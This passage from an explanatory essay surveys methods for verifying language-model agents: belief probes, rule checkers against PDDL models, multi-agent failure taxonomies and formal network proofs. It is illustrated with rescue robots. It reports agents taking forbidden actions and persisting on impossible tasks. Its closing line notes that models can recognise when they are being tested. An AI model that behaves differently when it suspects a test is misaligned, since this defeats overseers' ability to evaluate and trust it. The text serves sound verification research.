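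A researcher can test whether a model uses a representation by altering the model's activations and seeing what changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If the researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that the representation guided the advice.

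Accuracy is an awkward criterion for a verifier, who most wants to find false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein treat true beliefs as a starting point because a method that reliably finds them can then be used to look for systematic mistakes. This is reasonable, but it makes uniformity essential, since a probe tested only on true beliefs has to keep working when the model is wrong.

### What the probes find

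The most favourable results come from problems where the correct belief can be calculated. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used 40 hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and produce visible symbols. An ideal observer can calculate the probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. The researchers gave sequences of these symbols to off-the-shelf language models and trained linear probes to recover the probabilities from the language models' activations. The probes fitted the correct probabilities well on data held back from training, and better than controls that used shuffled or random beliefs.

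This is strong evidence that a model can represent uncertainty about something it can't see. But it isn't yet a general way to read beliefs. The researchers trained a separate probe for each sequence and used only positions after at least 15,000 symbols, which is longer than a rescue robot could wait before acting.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a case closer to the searcher. The language model GPT-OSS-20B navigated grids that it could see in full. Probes on its activations, taken before it began to reason, predicted whether each cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A verifier could compare the resulting map with the real grid. The probes became less accurate at locating the agent and the goal as the grids grew.

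*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on uniformity. The researchers wrote true and false statements of increasing difficulty, from "The city of Paris is in France" to ones that require counting cities or doing several steps of arithmetic. They trained a linear probe at every layer of four models and tested each probe on other kinds of statement.

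The results below are for the main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

| Statements used to train the probe | Statements used to test it | Score |
|---|---|---|
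| Single facts, layers 4 to 10 | The same kind of fact with "not" | About 0 |
| One-step arithmetic, layer 25 | Facts, negated facts and pairs of facts | 0.96 on average |
| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting over five cities | Counting over five cities | 0.82 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | Below 0.65 |

The reversed result appears in layers where the same probe is almost perfect on sentences without "not". It disappears in the middle layers, so a researcher who examined only one layer could overestimate or underestimate the problem. The wording around a statement matters too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the direction that separated true from false became almost perpendicular to the original one.

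The counting results matter most for the searcher, because its belief that "the area is empty" summarises nine separate facts, much as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany" summarises five. A probe trained on the simpler counting task did little better than guessing on the harder one. Even the probe trained on the harder task ranked the false statement above the true one in about 18% of pairs. A verifier could test the belief about each square separately, but the searcher's decision to leave depends on the summary.

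These models were small, with two to nine billion parameters, and the results may not apply to larger ones or to reasoning models. The probes also read only the final position in the text and could find only linear patterns. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the directions with what the models did, so they didn't test the criterion of use.

It remains unclear what a probe measures, even in larger models. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that truth probes trained on plain text scored 0.92 on chat-format statements in a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.99 in an 8-billion-parameter model. But the paper warns that its probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

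A verifier also needs to distinguish `B ¬p` from `¬B p`, which a probe that sorts every statement into true or false can't do. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a probe with separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither". For the searcher, "neither" could represent a square it hasn't checked.

Beliefs may also shift as the text grows. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate how probable a model considers a statement after it receives further information. The model's initial confidence predicted a meaningful part of a belief's stability, but not all of it. A verifier who finds a confident belief at the start of a mission therefore can't assume it will last.

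### From a belief to an action

Even an accurate reading of an agent's beliefs matters only if it helps explain what the agent does. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) therefore looks for beliefs in the representation that feeds into the choice of action, and uses only linear probes. The network's components first apply linear operations to that representation, so they could also pick up any information that a linear probe recovers. A successful probe shows that the information is available for the decision, which is necessary but not sufficient for the network to use it.

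*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes between an agent having mistaken beliefs and using its beliefs poorly. A language model moves through a grid where it must collect a key and unlock a door. The researchers use probes to estimate what the agent believes about its state, and they infer how much it values each state from its choices. They use both to calculate the expected loss from the agent's choice of action, which they divide into the part due to uncertainty about the state and the part due to acting against its beliefs.

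For example, suppose a robot believes there is a 70% chance that a person is behind the left wall and a 30% chance that the person is behind the right. Going to the correct wall is worth 1 and going to the wrong one is worth 0. With perfect information, the robot would always score 1. Given its belief, its best choice is the left wall, which is worth 0.7 on average. If it goes right, it can expect only 0.3, which is 0.7 less than with perfect information. Uncertainty accounts for 0.3 of that loss, and acting against its belief accounts for the other 0.4.

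In a BDI program, this kind of gap points to a fault in a plan, which the programmer can find and correct. In a language model, it might mean that the model didn't use its belief, that the probe misread the belief, or that the researchers misjudged what the model values. The division helps with diagnosis only if independent evidence supports the other two measurements.

AJPF evaluates `B p` in every state a program can reach. A probe gives only a fallible reading on observed runs, and nobody can list all the states of a large language model. Probes might therefore support runtime monitoring of beliefs, but they don't make model checking possible.

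### Checking each action against formal rules

A verifier can also check an agent's actions instead of its beliefs. It compares them with a written model of the task, which specifies when each action is permitted and what it changes. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, measured how often language-model agents obey such rules.

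They wrote 50 tasks in five domains, ten of them impossible, in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The agents received only descriptions in ordinary English, while the hidden PDDL model determined whether each action was permitted, whether the agent had reached the goal, and whether any plan could reach it. The researchers tested four language models in two settings:

- **Offline:** the model produced a complete plan or declared the task impossible. The researchers tried six styles of prompt, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning.
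- **Online:** the agent acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state whenever it liked. An action that the rules didn't permit ended the attempt. The researchers tried three designs, including one with a critic and one that reflected on earlier attempts.

The best offline combination solved 78% of the possible tasks, while the best online result was 40%. This is surprising because an online agent could have asked for the task description, planned exactly as in the offline setting and then carried out the plan. The researchers set the step limit high enough to allow this, so the shortfall comes from the agents and not from a harder task.

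The record of each action shows that agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and that most failed attempts ended with a forbidden action. A success rate alone would not have distinguished an agent that broke a rule on its first move from one that followed the rules but never reached the goal. Neither the critic nor the reflection improved on the basic design.

A single-minded agent, in Rao and Georgeff's sense, gives up an intention once it no longer believes it can succeed. The language-model agents recognised an impossible task in fewer than 10% of attempts, although they almost never gave up on a possible one. A lifter that behaved this way would keep working on an immovable slab, much like a blindly committed one, and might break other rules while trying.

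Some of the models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, were old by October 2026, and results varied more between models than between prompts or designs. Newer models may do much better. The method will stay useful longer than the results, because the same hidden rules can test any later model without relying on its explanations or on another model's judgment.

The study shows how often a rule checker would find a forbidden action to stop, but it doesn't show how well agents would perform with a checker in place. A deployed checker would refuse the action and let the agent try again. *RunAgent* (2026) follows this pattern when it carries out plans written in ordinary language. It checks each step's output against constraints and, where a step needs code, generates and checks the code until it is valid or the attempts run out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite earlier work in which reliable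 external checkers improved models' plans, while the models' criticism of their own plans made the plans worse.

A rule checker has the same strengths as the protocol monitors used in electronic markets, and needs no access to the model. It can prevent the lifter from dragging a raised slab if it knows the slab is raised. But each rule has to describe a forbidden action, and the searcher takes no single forbidden action when it leaves after a careless search. Someone would have to write a rule about the whole search, such as "don't leave before visiting nine squares".

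Longer tasks are harder to verify. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes plans of 5 to 30 actions as manageable for current verifiers and plans of 50 to more than 500 actions as beyond existing methods. The risk of error also grows with each action. If each action has an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule, an agent has a 74% chance of completing 30 actions without a violation, but less than a 1% chance of completing 500. A checker that examines one action at a time can still work on a long task, but it can't establish in advance that the whole plan will succeed.

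### Teams of language models

The study of planning claims tested agents working alone, but teamwork introduces further failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined records of language-model teams and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. For example, an agent may ignore what another has told it, or the team may stop before it has finished.

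These failures call for different checks. A monitor can detect that a team stopped before any agent reported a result. Establishing that an agent ignored a message is much harder, because the agent may have considered it and reasonably disagreed. In a BDI team, the verifier could check whether the message became a belief and whether any plan used it.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* concludes that checking each agent in a team separately isn't enough, because agents communicate, delegate trust and interact in unplanned ways. The assume-guarantee argument did check the two rescue robots separately, but it relied on a complete list of the messages each could receive. Two language models that exchange free text have no such list. Developers could restore it by requiring messages in a fixed format, such as a grid position, and having a written shell reject everything else. The verifier could then check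 the lifter's shell against all nine positions, but the searcher could no longer warn the lifter about a gas leak that nobody had foreseen.

### Proofs about the neural network itself

Verifiers can sometimes prove a result about a neural network directly. The usual form is that for every input within certain limits, the output stays within certain limits. Take a tiny network that looks for edges in an image. Its inputs are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, a and b, each between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two internal units:

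`u = max(0, a − b)` and `v = max(0, b − a)`

The network reports an edge if u + v is greater than 0.5. Since a and b differ by at most 0.2, neither unit can exceed 0.2, so their sum can't exceed 0.4. The network therefore never reports an edge for these inputs. This argument covers all of them, which no set of tests could do because there are infinitely many.

If the network reported an edge above 0.3, this quick estimate would no longer settle whether the property holds. The verifier would have to consider a ≥ b and a < b separately. In each case one unit is zero, so the sum is at most 0.2 and the property still holds. A network with 100 units, each of which may be zero or positive, has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) such cases. Verification software can exclude many of them at once, but the general problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast in every case.

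This kind of proof suits a small network with a narrow task, such as turning a rover's sensor readings into a belief about obstacles. A language model is harder to verify this way because it is much larger, and because someone would have to define mathematically the set of all messages that mean "the wall is unstable" and the set of all safe replies to them.

Testing can't easily replace the missing proof where failures must be extremely rare. Sifakis puts the acceptable rate for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and considers this currently impossible with AI components. To show such a rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 million hours without a failure. That would take ten thousand machines more than three years of continuous running, and a new version of the model could require starting the test again. A written shell is attractive partly because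 it can confine the model to decisions where a much higher failure rate is acceptable.

### What would settle the question

A useful experiment would put the same language model in charge of simulated rescue missions, where researchers know the position of every person and slab. To test whether a probe detects beliefs, they would give the model misleading sensor readings in some missions. If the sensor shows nobody in a square that contains a person, a probe that detects the model's belief should output "empty", while a probe that only tracks the truth should not.

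The researchers would then alter the representation so that it encodes "occupied", without changing the text. A robot that uses the belief should go back to check the square. They would need to repeat the test with new buildings, new wording and summaries such as "all nine squares are empty", and again after retraining the model. If the robot's moves changed as predicted in all these tests, a verifier would have good reason to treat the reading as `B`. If the probe was accurate but the alterations didn't affect the robot's moves, the probe would have found information that the model doesn't use.

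Researchers could use the same missions to compare a model restricted by a rule checker with one inside a BDI shell. The missions for both should include immovable slabs, to show which agents give up and ask for help. If the rule checker prevented as many dangerous actions as the shell, and the robots rescued as many people with either, the shell's beliefs and intentions would add little to safety, though they might still help to explain a failure. If the shell prevented more harm, the number of rescues would show how much flexibility was lost. Some missions would have to look like ordinary work, because Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models can sometimes recognise a test.
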